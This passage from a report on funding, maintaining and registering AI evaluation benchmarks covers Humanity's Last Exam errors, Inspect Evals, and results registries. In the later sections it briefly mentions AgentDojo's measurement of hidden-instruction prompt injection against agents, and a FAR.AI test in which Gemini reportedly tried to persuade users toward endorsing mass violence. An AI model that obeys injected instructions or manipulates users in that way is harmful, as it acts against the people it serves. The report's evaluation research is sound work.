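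Prizes can influence what researchers build. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, required entrants to measure safety separately from general ability, which doesn't bring a benchmark more citations. But prize money is irregular. The center had cancelled an earlier benchmark competition, apparently because it lost the funding.

### Paying by the question

The Center for AI Safety built Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. The Center's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and people with more accepted questions would be listed higher. Scale AI provided the prize money and helped judge the questions,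 according to the Center's *Competition Terms*.

For many contributors, the credit may have been worth more than the money. One contributor's web page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 14 accepted questions and a $500 prize, or about $36 per question. It also lists a new Erdős number of 3, meaning that three co-authorship links connect the contributor to the mathematician Paul Erdős.

These rewards favoured people who wrote many questions that AI models couldn't answer. Scale AI reports that contributors tried more than 70,000 questions on leading models, of which 13,000 went to expert review and 3,000 made the first public release. Selecting questions that models get wrong also tends to select questions whose official answers are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter would keep 190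 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so the filter alone would raise the error rate from 5% to 21%.

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, estimated that published research contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's organisers then checked a health-focused subset and put the error rate at 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as wrong. Expert review could have removed many of these errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

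Later audits found errors in other subjects too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that the official answers to 16 of 99 physics questions were wrong or physically impossible. All 99 questions required several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ for the rest of the physics section.

The largest repair came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside experts, AI models and the company's own reviewers checked all 2,500 questions in the final exam. They approved 668 as released, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the exam, but not all of them had incorrect answers. The revisions also covered unclear wording and flawed explanations, and some uncertain questions needed expertise that the reviewers lacked. Still, eight models scored 7 to 10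 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam than on the original.

The organisers had also offered a bounty in early 2025 for reports of major errors, payable only to the first person to report each one. The terms barred participants from posting the errors publicly, so someone who found many mistakes had to choose between claiming the money and promptly publishing an audit. The bounty closed on 21 March 2025, and the later audits show that many errors remained.

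Paying for each prompt that makes a chatbot fail would give a safety dataset the same weakness as Humanity's Last Exam, which tests ability rather than safety. A prompt would nearly always qualify for payment if the scoring rule wrongly marked safe replies to it as dangerous.

### Paid maintainers at Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is the clearest case of funders paying to maintain AI evaluations. It is a public collection of benchmarks rewritten for Inspect AI, the testing framework of the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the collection began in May 2024 with a few examples. The institute officially launched it that November with Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre.

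Inspect Evals was launched because many organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review (Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*). With a shared version, one fix could reach every user who installed the update.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the repository's first eight months from the maintainers' perspective. The UK AI Security Institute paid for development and maintenance, while Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for coordinating volunteers. By mid-2025 the repository had more than 70 evaluations.

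Volunteer engineers worked in five-week cohorts, and one paid project manager supervised five to ten of them. After a week of training, each volunteer wrote a plan describing what the benchmark covered, how it scored replies and how to check the new version. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before any coding began. Volunteers then wrote the code in stages, tested one another's work on part of the data, and submitted it with a report of the results.

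For every contribution, automated tests also looked for broken code, and reviewers read logs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. These checks can catch faults that are not apparent from a score alone. If a simulated web browser crashes whenever an agent opens it, for example, the agent will score zero and look incompetent.

Contributors also had to show that a model's score on the new version came within 5% of its score on the original. Mismatches were fairly common, because benchmark authors often left out details such as the model's exact settings. Someone had to repeat the manual tests whenever the code changed.

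Academic credit still had some influence on which benchmarks received paid maintenance. The maintainers favoured benchmarks with many citations and those from major companies or academic groups, although they also tried to fill gaps in coverage. These are sensible ways to find tests that people will use, but a little-known test of scams in Hausa would have been less likely than a famous coding test to get a paid maintainer, and therefore less likely to become easy to use.

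### What a $100 check can establish

Running a whole benchmark to check a new version can be expensive, so contributors often ran a random sample that cost at most $100 or covered 10% to 20% of the data. The 95% margin of error for such a sample is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of items. At 70% accuracy, 100 items give a margin of about nine percentage points. A sample of that size can't confirm that two versions match within five points, if that is what the 5% rule means. Confirming it would take about 323 items, even if the original score were exact.

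With 100 items, the model's score on a faithful copy would fall outside the five-point range about 23% of the time, and somebody would have to investigate a problem that didn't exist. A faulty copy on which the model's true accuracy was 60% would pass about 18% of the time.

Better sampling could reduce the computing needed to run evaluations. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a method called tinyBenchmarks, which reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%, by choosing informative questions instead of drawing them at random. Researchers have cut the computing needed for some fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the best reduction for agent tests is only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

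Agent tests are also the ones that cost the most to run:

| Test | Cost of one complete run | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | $4 to $1,600 | 50 software bugs |
| Online Mind2Web | $5 to $1,610 | 300 tasks on websites |
| GAIA | $7.80 to $2,829 | General assistant tasks |
| MLE-Bench | About $5,500 | 75 machine-learning competitions |
| PaperBench | About $9,500 | Replicating 20 research papers |

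The ranges are wide because the cost depends on the model, the software around it and how much text the model may produce. $100 would cover three bugs at the top price for SWE-bench Verified Mini, and less than one paper on PaperBench. An agent may fail every task in a sample this small, so contributors to Inspect Evals had to check the logs for obvious faults.

A single run can also mislead. Hugging Face cites an agent that succeeded 60% of the time on one run, but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed on eight in a row. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 to test nine models once on nine benchmarks. Running each test eight times would cost about $320,000.

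These tests measure ability, but an agent-safety benchmark that needs long sessions in a simulated office or website would cost a similar amount to run. A university team might be able to build such a benchmark but not afford to rerun it on every new model. The price of a given level of performance tends to fall, but this helps less with the newest models, which are usually the ones regulators want tested.

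### Growth without enough staff

By September 2025, Inspect Evals had more than 90 evaluations and was short of money. Arcadia Impact had managed it under contract to the UK AI Security Institute since January, delivering work worth roughly £110,000, including some related work outside the project. According to *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact's public appeal for funds, the team had asked to expand from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. Budget limits and a new tax requirement reduced the team to 1.2.

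The team had about 47 evaluations per full-time worker when it had 1.5 staff, assuming the collection then held about 70. With 90 evaluations and 1.2 staff, the figure rises to 75. The team calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to respond to most bug reports and code submissions within its target times, but it expected to have fewer than 45.

The team sought $50,000 to raise its September–November budget to £90,000, enough for about three full-time staff. That budget works out to £1,000 per evaluation for three months, or £4,000 a year, though it also covered adding new evaluations and improving old ones. At that rate, one of SafeBench's top prizes could have paid to maintain several benchmarks for years.

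Donors provided the $50,000 through Manifund, a website where individuals can fund projects. Two donors wrote that a larger funder should take over in the long run. Another programmer who contributed to Inspect was living from month to month, according to a Manifund appeal for a further $10,000 to cover the next month until long-term funding arrived.

The appeal is also good evidence of what the earlier money had and hadn't achieved, although its authors had an interest in making the shortage look serious. Staff at the UK institute praised the collection for giving them consistent versions of many tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, on the copy in Inspect Evals, which British public money had helped provide. Cybench had also been one of the three top winners of SafeBench, a philanthropically funded prize.

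Users didn't fully trust the code in Inspect Evals. Eight government staff in two countries gave detailed feedback, and they and other users reported problems including crashes, badly configured tools and faults that changed scores without any error message. Some users therefore repeated the quality checks themselves, although Inspect Evals was meant to prevent this duplication. Arcadia Impact blamed the problems partly on weak incentives for benchmark authors to test their code thoroughly.

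Contributors quoted in the team's fundraising appeal described very fast reviews, sometimes within a day, while others complained that slow responses were a significant problem. The team had set its target times in response to those complaints, so the praise may be about later reviews. People who agree to endorse a fundraising appeal are also likely to be satisfied users.

### The end of the single package

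By May 2026, Inspect Evals had more than 120 evaluations, and its maintainers concluded they could not maintain the quality and compatibility of everything in one software package. On 8 May they stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and list it in a shared register. Existing evaluations stayed in the package.

More staff might have delayed this decision but would not have removed its main cause. Evaluations in one package share software libraries, and an update that one evaluation needs may break another. Most pairs of evaluations never conflict, but growing from 70 evaluations to 120, a 71% increase, nearly triples the number of pairs that could, from 2,415 to 7,140. Fixing the version of every library keeps results stable, but then evaluations that need different versions can't be installed together.

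Users wanted assurance that every evaluation was reliable, but authors found the lengthy quality checks a burden. The new arrangement makes it easier to share an evaluation, but authors must again maintain new code themselves, and they earn little credit for that work.

Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November. The release credits the UK institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute with helping to found the project, but names no current funder. The project's maintainers now accept code changes only from people they have already approved. Others can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. This policy saves reviewers time but makes it harder for outsiders to contribute a repair.

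### What paid maintenance left undone

Keeping a test running doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. For example, Inspect Evals was still offering TruthfulQA's outdated multiple-choice formats in February 2026. The maintainers' rule that a new version must match the original's scores may encourage keeping such flaws. A copy that corrected 60 wrong answers could fail the check because its scores, though more accurate, would differ from the original's.

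The collection also preserves little evidence behind past results. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) examined 124 evaluations in one fixed version of the collection, looking for the model outputs, scoring decisions and other records needed to reconstruct a published result. Only 14 had enough records to do this. The other 110 may still run correctly, but a new run produces new outputs, which can't show how an old score was obtained.

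Missing records matter most when a benchmark allows several scoring rules. AgentDojo, another top SafeBench winner, measures how often hidden instructions trick an agent into doing what an attacker wants. Under its published rule, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented rule, applied to the same replies, the success rates were 32.0% and 19.7%, reversing the order. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was the most resistant under both. A buyer choosing between Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini would need to know which rule produced the scores.

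The funders paid for tests that people could run, and storing the full history of results was never the maintainers' main task, so it would be unfair to call the 110 missing records a failure of the funding. Inspect Evals improved access to benchmarks and gave users someone to contact when the code broke. Its records don't show how much it helped, because no one seems to have compared error rates or use before and after a benchmark joined the collection.

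Philanthropic funders may also prefer funding new tests to maintaining existing ones. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes three grants for evaluation, totalling $763,000. Two groups developing or running tests of whether models manipulate people received $700,000, and a public dashboard for comparing results received $63,000. None of the grants was mainly for repairing existing benchmarks. However, this is one fund's giving over six months, and the new tests met an urgent need at the European Union's AI Office.

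### Longer experience in other fields

Public funding has a longer record in search-engine research. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) since 1992. TREC gives researchers shared collections of documents and queries, with human judgements of which documents answer each query. A 2010 study by RTI International for NIST estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners invested in TREC had brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits.

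The estimate is stronger evidence for funding shared tests in general than for funding repairs. It includes the benefits of creating new collections and bringing researchers together each year, and it relies partly on what users believed TREC was worth to them. But TREC also suggests that paying one institution to produce new test material regularly could make upkeep attractive. Researchers then get something new to publish on, and the test doesn't depend on a single set of questions staying useful for decades.

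Databases can die when nobody provides for their long-term upkeep. Teresa Attwood and two colleagues reported in 2015 that more than 60% of the biological databases they had traced were dead within 18 years. Some had probably outlived their purpose, so not every closure was a loss. Survival figures alone also can't show that money keeps databases alive, because funders are more likely to support databases that already have many users. For a safety benchmark, staying available would not be enough, because it needs new items as models learn the old ones.

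### Keeping funders at a distance

AI companies could easily afford to maintain public safety tests. At Arcadia Impact's rates, three full-time staff would cost about £360,000 a year. But a company that pays for a test of its own models has reason to prefer a lenient one. It could choose a builder who avoids awkward topics, or let a contract lapse after an embarrassing result, without asking anyone to change a score.

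Companies sometimes want strict tests. Models soon reach top scores on a lenient test of ability, and the company can then no longer use it to show progress. A company that bases its own decisions on a safety test also needs to know about real dangers, if only to avoid lawsuits. The risk of leniency is therefore greatest when a company wants a safety score mainly to reassure customers or regulators.

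OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. In January 2025, critics objected that Epoch AI had not disclosed the funding until the previous month, and that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists the development work and two 2026 projects for OpenAI: an audit of FrontierMath's data and a program for checking solutions to unsolved problems.

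Epoch's funding page gives sums for most large donations, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath, but not for work done for companies. Readers can see that OpenAI is a client but not how much Epoch depends on its money. Epoch says it insists on full editorial independence over work it can publish. General donations make that independence easier to uphold, and Coefficient Giving alone gave $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

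Company-funded corrections to a benchmark can introduce bias even if every correction is right. Suppose a chatbot replies safely to 450 of a benchmark's 500 prompts. The scoring marks 20 of its safe replies as dangerous and 20 of its dangerous replies as safe. These errors cancel out, so the chatbot gets the correct score of 90%. If its developer pays reviewers to examine only the replies marked as dangerous, they will correct the first 20 errors and miss the other 20, and the score will rise to 94%.

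OpenAI's 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that its model had not solved consistently, so it was unlikely to reveal tests that accepted bad solutions. Alibaba, which also develops AI models, used a better safeguard by having experts examine every question in Humanity's Last Exam. Reviewers of a safety benchmark should also check a random sample of the replies that passed.

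A funder can also give up control over decisions that affect its own results. Several developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the maintainers and benchmarks. Six companies could cover the £360,000 by paying £60,000 each. The contract could bar the companies from seeing private test items and from delaying publication, and the maintainers could publish every payment and correction. The companies would still share an interest in easy tests, so tests that none of them wants would still need public or philanthropic money.

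One such test came from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. Founders Pledge reports that the test found Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though the model refused direct requests to do so. Google then built its own tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from a funder of FAR.AI's later work, but it illustrates why a company shouldn't be the only one deciding which tests to pay for.

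Government funding avoids the commercial conflict but has other weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute was both the main funder of Inspect Evals and one of its most important users, and the maintainers tried to keep time free for urgent requests from such users. That may have left less time for academics with no budget. A three-month contract, like the one for autumn 2025, also gives any funder great influence, because the maintainers must soon ask for more funding. Funding for several years, with a fixed share reserved for repairs that outside users request, would reduce both problems.

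## Registries of evaluations and their results

Even when somebody pays to maintain a benchmark, users have to find the right version, and the people who repair it earn little academic credit. A registry (a shared, structured list of evaluations or their results) could help with both problems, but registries differ in what they contain and how carefully anyone checks it.

A catalogue, such as SafetyPrompts.com, describes datasets and links to them. A curated repository stores the data itself, and its curators review what they accept. The Inspect Evals Register points to fixed versions of the code that runs each test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of results taken from papers, leaderboards and test logs.

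| Kind | What people submit | Who checks it | What a user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of datasets | A suggestion for the list | The catalogue's editor | A description and a link |
| Register of code | A short file pointing to one version of an evaluation | Software, an AI model and human maintainers | Instructions for running that exact version |
| Database of results | Scores, with whatever is known about the test settings | Mostly software that checks the format | Scores from many sources in one format |
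| Curated repository | Data and documentation | Curators or outside experts | Reviewed files, a version number and a contact person |

### A catalogue with one maintainer

Röttger and colleagues had two team members examine each candidate dataset for the review behind SafetyPrompts.com. They recorded 23 pieces of information about every dataset they included, and published the rejected candidates with the reasons for rejecting them. These records can help a company check a dataset's licence before building a test on it. In December 2024, 15 of the 144 datasets prohibited commercial use and another 15 stated no licence.

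The reviewers did not check whether the labels were correct or whether the code ran, so a listing shows that a dataset deals with safety and was available for download, but is not evidence of its quality.

Röttger maintains the website, promises only to try to update it regularly, and asks readers to report missing datasets by email or on Twitter. Anyone relying on its April 2025 version in December 2026 would miss 20 months of new work. Unlike broken code, an outdated catalogue produces no error message to alert its users.

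### How an evaluation enters the Inspect Evals Register

For new evaluations, the register has replaced the shared Inspect Evals package. The guide from Inspect Evals describes the process:

1. The author puts the evaluation in a public GitHub repository, with a standard project file so that other people can install it. The code has to use Inspect AI and mark each task in a way that Inspect AI recognises.
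2. The author writes a short metadata file with the evaluation's title, description, tasks and location. The file also gives a 40-character code, called a commit hash, that identifies one exact saved version of the repository.
3. The author submits the file on GitHub. Software checks its format, confirms that the repository is public and the saved version exists, and looks for evaluations or tasks with the same name. Nobody can waive these checks.
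4. For new entries and significant updates, Anthropic's model Claude reads the code. It looks for the promised tasks, compares the description with what the code does, and searches for security threats such as code that steals passwords. A failure blocks the entry, but a maintainer can waive the block.
5. A reviewer notifies anyone listed as the evaluation's maintainer before adding the entry. Users then get a page with the commands for downloading, installing and running that version.

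Pinning a benchmark to one version keeps scores comparable but delays corrections. If an author corrects 60 of the 500 reference answers in a household safety benchmark, people who follow the register's instructions will keep getting the old answers until somebody submits an update with the new commit hash. The register also stores only a link to the code, which stops working if the author deletes the repository.

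### Easy entry or assured quality

A benchmark with 60 wrong answers could pass all of these checks. Contributors to the old package had to show that a model's score on their version was close to its score on the original, but the register's checks don't compare scores. The maintainers still publish guidelines on validity and scoring, but authors can get a listing without following them.

Strict review can make the evaluations in a registry more reliable, but it can also reduce their number. Suppose that 100 authors each have an evaluation to share and that 20 of the evaluations have serious faults. A strict review might put off most authors and admit 38 sound evaluations and two faulty ones. An open register would list all 100. Its users would have 80 sound evaluations to choose from, but one in five of those listed would be faulty, compared with one in 20 under strict review. A researcher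 who can read the code may prefer the open register, while an official with a week to decide whether a model is safe to release would probably prefer the reviewed one.

Inspect Evals hopes to reduce this trade-off by telling users which standards each evaluation meets, perhaps with a checklist or a single score. It is also considering minimum standards for entry. It cites as a precedent Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers. Helm's shared collection of packages also grew too large, and a central index of packages hosted by their authors replaced it.

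Quality labels may influence authors even when readers overlook them. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites research on the badges that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, awards after reviewers examine a paper's code and data. Papers that went through this process did not generally become more visible, but badges for making the material permanently available were linked to the material staying available.

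### The case for curated repositories

Longjohn and colleagues, who had worked as repository curators, argued in 2024 that repositories should intervene more. They wanted repositories to look for errors and ethical problems before releasing a dataset, collect users' complaints afterwards, and assign a new version number whenever a file changes. Each dataset would have a named contact and a permanent, citable identifier. If its creators withdrew it, the repository would replace the data with an explanation.

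The BUPA Liver Disorders dataset shows how much damage a missing explanation can do. It contains people's blood-test results and the number of alcoholic drinks they have per day, which is what a model should predict. The last column only divides the records into a training set and a test set. In many highly cited papers, researchers mistook it for the value to predict, so their results were meaningless.

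The example also shows the limits of the proposal. Both this dataset and the German Credit data, with its muddled categories, were in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which Longjohn's university runs. So a repository with curators can host serious errors for years. Catching them takes subject knowledge, and a general repository would need experts in dozens of subjects. A repository for safety tests would cover fewer subjects, but it might still need psychiatrists, chemists and Hausa speakers.

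Longjohn and colleagues suggest research grants and volunteer curators, who would work like the editors of an academic journal. They admit that nobody knows which incentives would work. They also support their case with examples and do not compare error rates in curated and uncurated repositories.

### A shared format for scattered results

Published scores for the same model on the same test often differ. Meta's early model LLaMA 65B, for example, has two reported MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, because different software ran the test. A reader who sees only one score has no reason to suspect a problem.

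Every Eval Ever began in February 2026 as a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. Its format has fields for who ran a test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used and what the score means. The last field matters because a score of 0.31 is good if it measures toxicity but poor if it measures the share of coding problems solved. An optional second file holds the individual prompts, replies and scores.

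Converters translate results from three widely used testing programs, including Inspect AI, and from many public leaderboards. Software then checks that each record has the required fields and flags likely duplicates, but it can't verify that a score is correct. Nobody can edit a record once the maintainers have accepted it. Under the project's rules, a correction becomes a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a notice.

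By May 2026 the public store held about 230,000 results, covering 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests on a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000, assuming 1,000 short questions per benchmark. The store saves that money only when somebody would otherwise have repeated a test. Many records also lack the details researchers need to rely on them. About 98% don't identify the service that ran the model, and a shared format can't recover information that the original testers never published.

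Records of individual replies are more revealing than overall scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, and compared their results with the official ones item by item. On one reasoning test, the official replies from the model Pythia were empty, and each had scored zero. In a safety test that counts dangerous replies, the same fault could produce a perfect score, because an empty reply contains no dangerous instructions.

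Collecting results can also expose weak comparisons. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) gathered published results from research on networks of linked data. In 57.3% of the papers that used the Cornell dataset, the best known result for a simple neural network beat every other type of method in the paper.

Hugging Face launched a results service, Community Evals, in the same month as Every Eval Ever. Anyone can submit a score for a model, and the service labels community submissions and keeps a history of changes, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). But a model's authors can hide results on its page, and they have the most reason to do so when a safety score is bad.

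A tool described in the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* partly solves this by copying scores to model pages with a link to the full record. If a developer hid the copy, the original would remain in Every Eval Ever. So far the tool handles four benchmarks, all tests of ability.

### Why many entries are variants

The figure of 2,273 overstates how many distinct tests the store contains. *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an article by IBM Research, which co-leads the project, says that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones. The 25 with the most results include "MMLU-PRO", "MMLU-Pro leaderboard", "helm_mmlu" and "global-mmlu-lite". The first two are the same benchmark from two sources. The count of models also includes duplicates, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is listed once with hyphens and once with spaces.

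These duplicates arise because records keep names from their original sources, and the maintainers leave users to decide which records belong together. This is inconvenient but defensible, because two tests with the same name may use different questions or scoring rules, and merging them would hide the difference. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* combines results automatically and acknowledges that some may come from incompatible procedures.

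None of the 25 benchmarks is mainly a safety test, though both versions of RewardBench, a test of models that grade replies, include a safety section. The store's size is therefore a poor measure of how much safety testing it documents.

### Credit for recorded use

A database of results could change academic credit because it records use directly. Suppose that researchers run a new safety benchmark 200 times, and that half of its items come from an older dataset. Those who publish will probably cite the new benchmark's paper, and the older authors may get nothing. If the registry recorded where the items came from, it could credit the older authors with

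200 runs × 50% of items = 100 uses

and the newer authors with the other 100. Many authors could benefit, since more than half of the 2024 datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review reused older material.

The registry could credit repairs in the same way. If somebody had corrected 60 of the benchmark's 500 items, or 12%, the registry could credit them with 12% of the benchmark's uses, or 24. That number would keep growing for as long as people ran the corrected version, whereas an audit paper is published only once.

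Every Eval Ever already has part of what a registry would need to track reused items. Its item-level records can include a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt and the reference answer. Identical items have identical hashes, so software could find reused items even if the new authors hadn't declared them. The hashes wouldn't match if someone had changed a word of the prompt or corrected the answer, so authors and maintainers would still have to report what they had borrowed or repaired.

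Dividing credit by the number of items is also crude. The newer authors may have picked the best 250 items out of 10,000 and written all the scoring code, work that could deserve more than half the credit. Any such count helps a career only if universities and funders accept it. OpenML, a machine-learning repository, already counts how often people use each dataset in experiments, but Longjohn and colleagues give no evidence that the counts have helped anyone get a job.

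Registries can also offer the kinds of credit that universities already recognise. Every Eval Ever gives co-authorship of its papers to people who contribute substantially to a release. López-Moreno and colleagues propose that journals and conferences review reports from outsiders who have reproduced a published result, and link successful reports to the original article. Only the first two successful reports per article would earn a badge, to encourage people to check more papers. This plan would give no further credit after the first report to someone who kept a benchmark running for five years.

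### How use counts could mislead

Authors could inflate their counts cheaply by running a benchmark a thousand times on a small model. The software behind Every Eval Ever would warn of duplicates but wouldn't reject them. In the example above, if the new benchmark's authors had done 150 of the 200 runs, only 25 of the older dataset's 100 uses would come from anyone else. A registry could instead count independent groups of users. This would require recording whether the tester had built the benchmark, whereas Every Eval Ever records whether the tester had built the model.

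Result counts can mislead even if nobody cheats. The "benchmark" with the most results in Every Eval Ever, at 8,104, is a data feed from the company Artificial Analysis that combines test scores with prices and speeds. The next six rank so high almost entirely because Hugging Face chose them as the tests for a single leaderboard. Hugging Face is the source of 27,444 results, or 4,574 for each of the six, and three of the six have exactly 4,574 results in total.

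Counts of use would probably favour famous benchmarks, as citation counts do. In the graph-learning papers, old datasets with known problems were still gaining popularity. If a good test of scam messages in Hausa got ten uses a year, the count wouldn't show whether few people needed it or few had heard of it. A benchmark that several companies run privately before every release could appear to have no users.

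More detailed records would make the counts easier to check, but publishing prompts and reference answers risks contamination. For private tests, a registry could publish only hashes, which would let the owner of an older dataset detect exact copies without making the questions public.

### The closure of Papers with Code

Credit recorded in a registry is useful only while someone maintains it. Papers with Code, a website Ott and colleagues used to study how benchmarks spread, launched in 2018. It linked machine-learning papers to code and results, and outsiders could add entries. López-Moreno and colleagues recount that when Facebook's AI group took over the site in 2019, users were promised it would stay "neutral, open and free". The site shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, an online-learning company.

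Much of the data survived. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has about 576,000 records of papers, 300,000 links between papers and code, 15,000 records of datasets, 8,730 of methods and 2,250 of evaluation tables. Hugging Face copied them from the project's public files as they stood at the end of July. López-Moreno and colleagues say the lost information, including past results and links to independent code, is not fully recoverable. Since the archive holds large collections of both, the loss of old records was probably smaller than their account suggests.

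The archive can preserve old warnings about datasets, but it doesn't replace the service because nobody adds new ones. Longjohn and colleagues had cited a Papers with Code page as an example of good practice because it warned readers that the creators of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, had withdrawn it over offensive content.

Hugging Face's results pages are a partial substitute. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that the pages cover only models publicly available on Hugging Face, which excludes many commercial models that regulators want tested. In 2026 a Hugging Face engineer relaunched Papers with Code at a new address, using AI agents to extract results from papers. The engineer wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that they were the only person checking the results for the time being. In the same discussion, a commenter who claimed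 to have managed the original site at Facebook said the company had let it "rot".

López-Moreno and colleagues conclude that journals and conferences should be responsible for checking published code, since they depend less on one company's priorities. But journals can stop operating too. ReScience C, a peer-reviewed journal for replications which they mention, has apparently been inactive since 2019.

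People were able to rescue Papers with Code because its data files were public. A registry of safety evaluations could likewise publish full copies of its records every month, so that they would survive if it closed. While the registry is open, somebody still has to check submissions, replace dead links and answer users, and a funder who pays only for the website will leave that work to volunteers.
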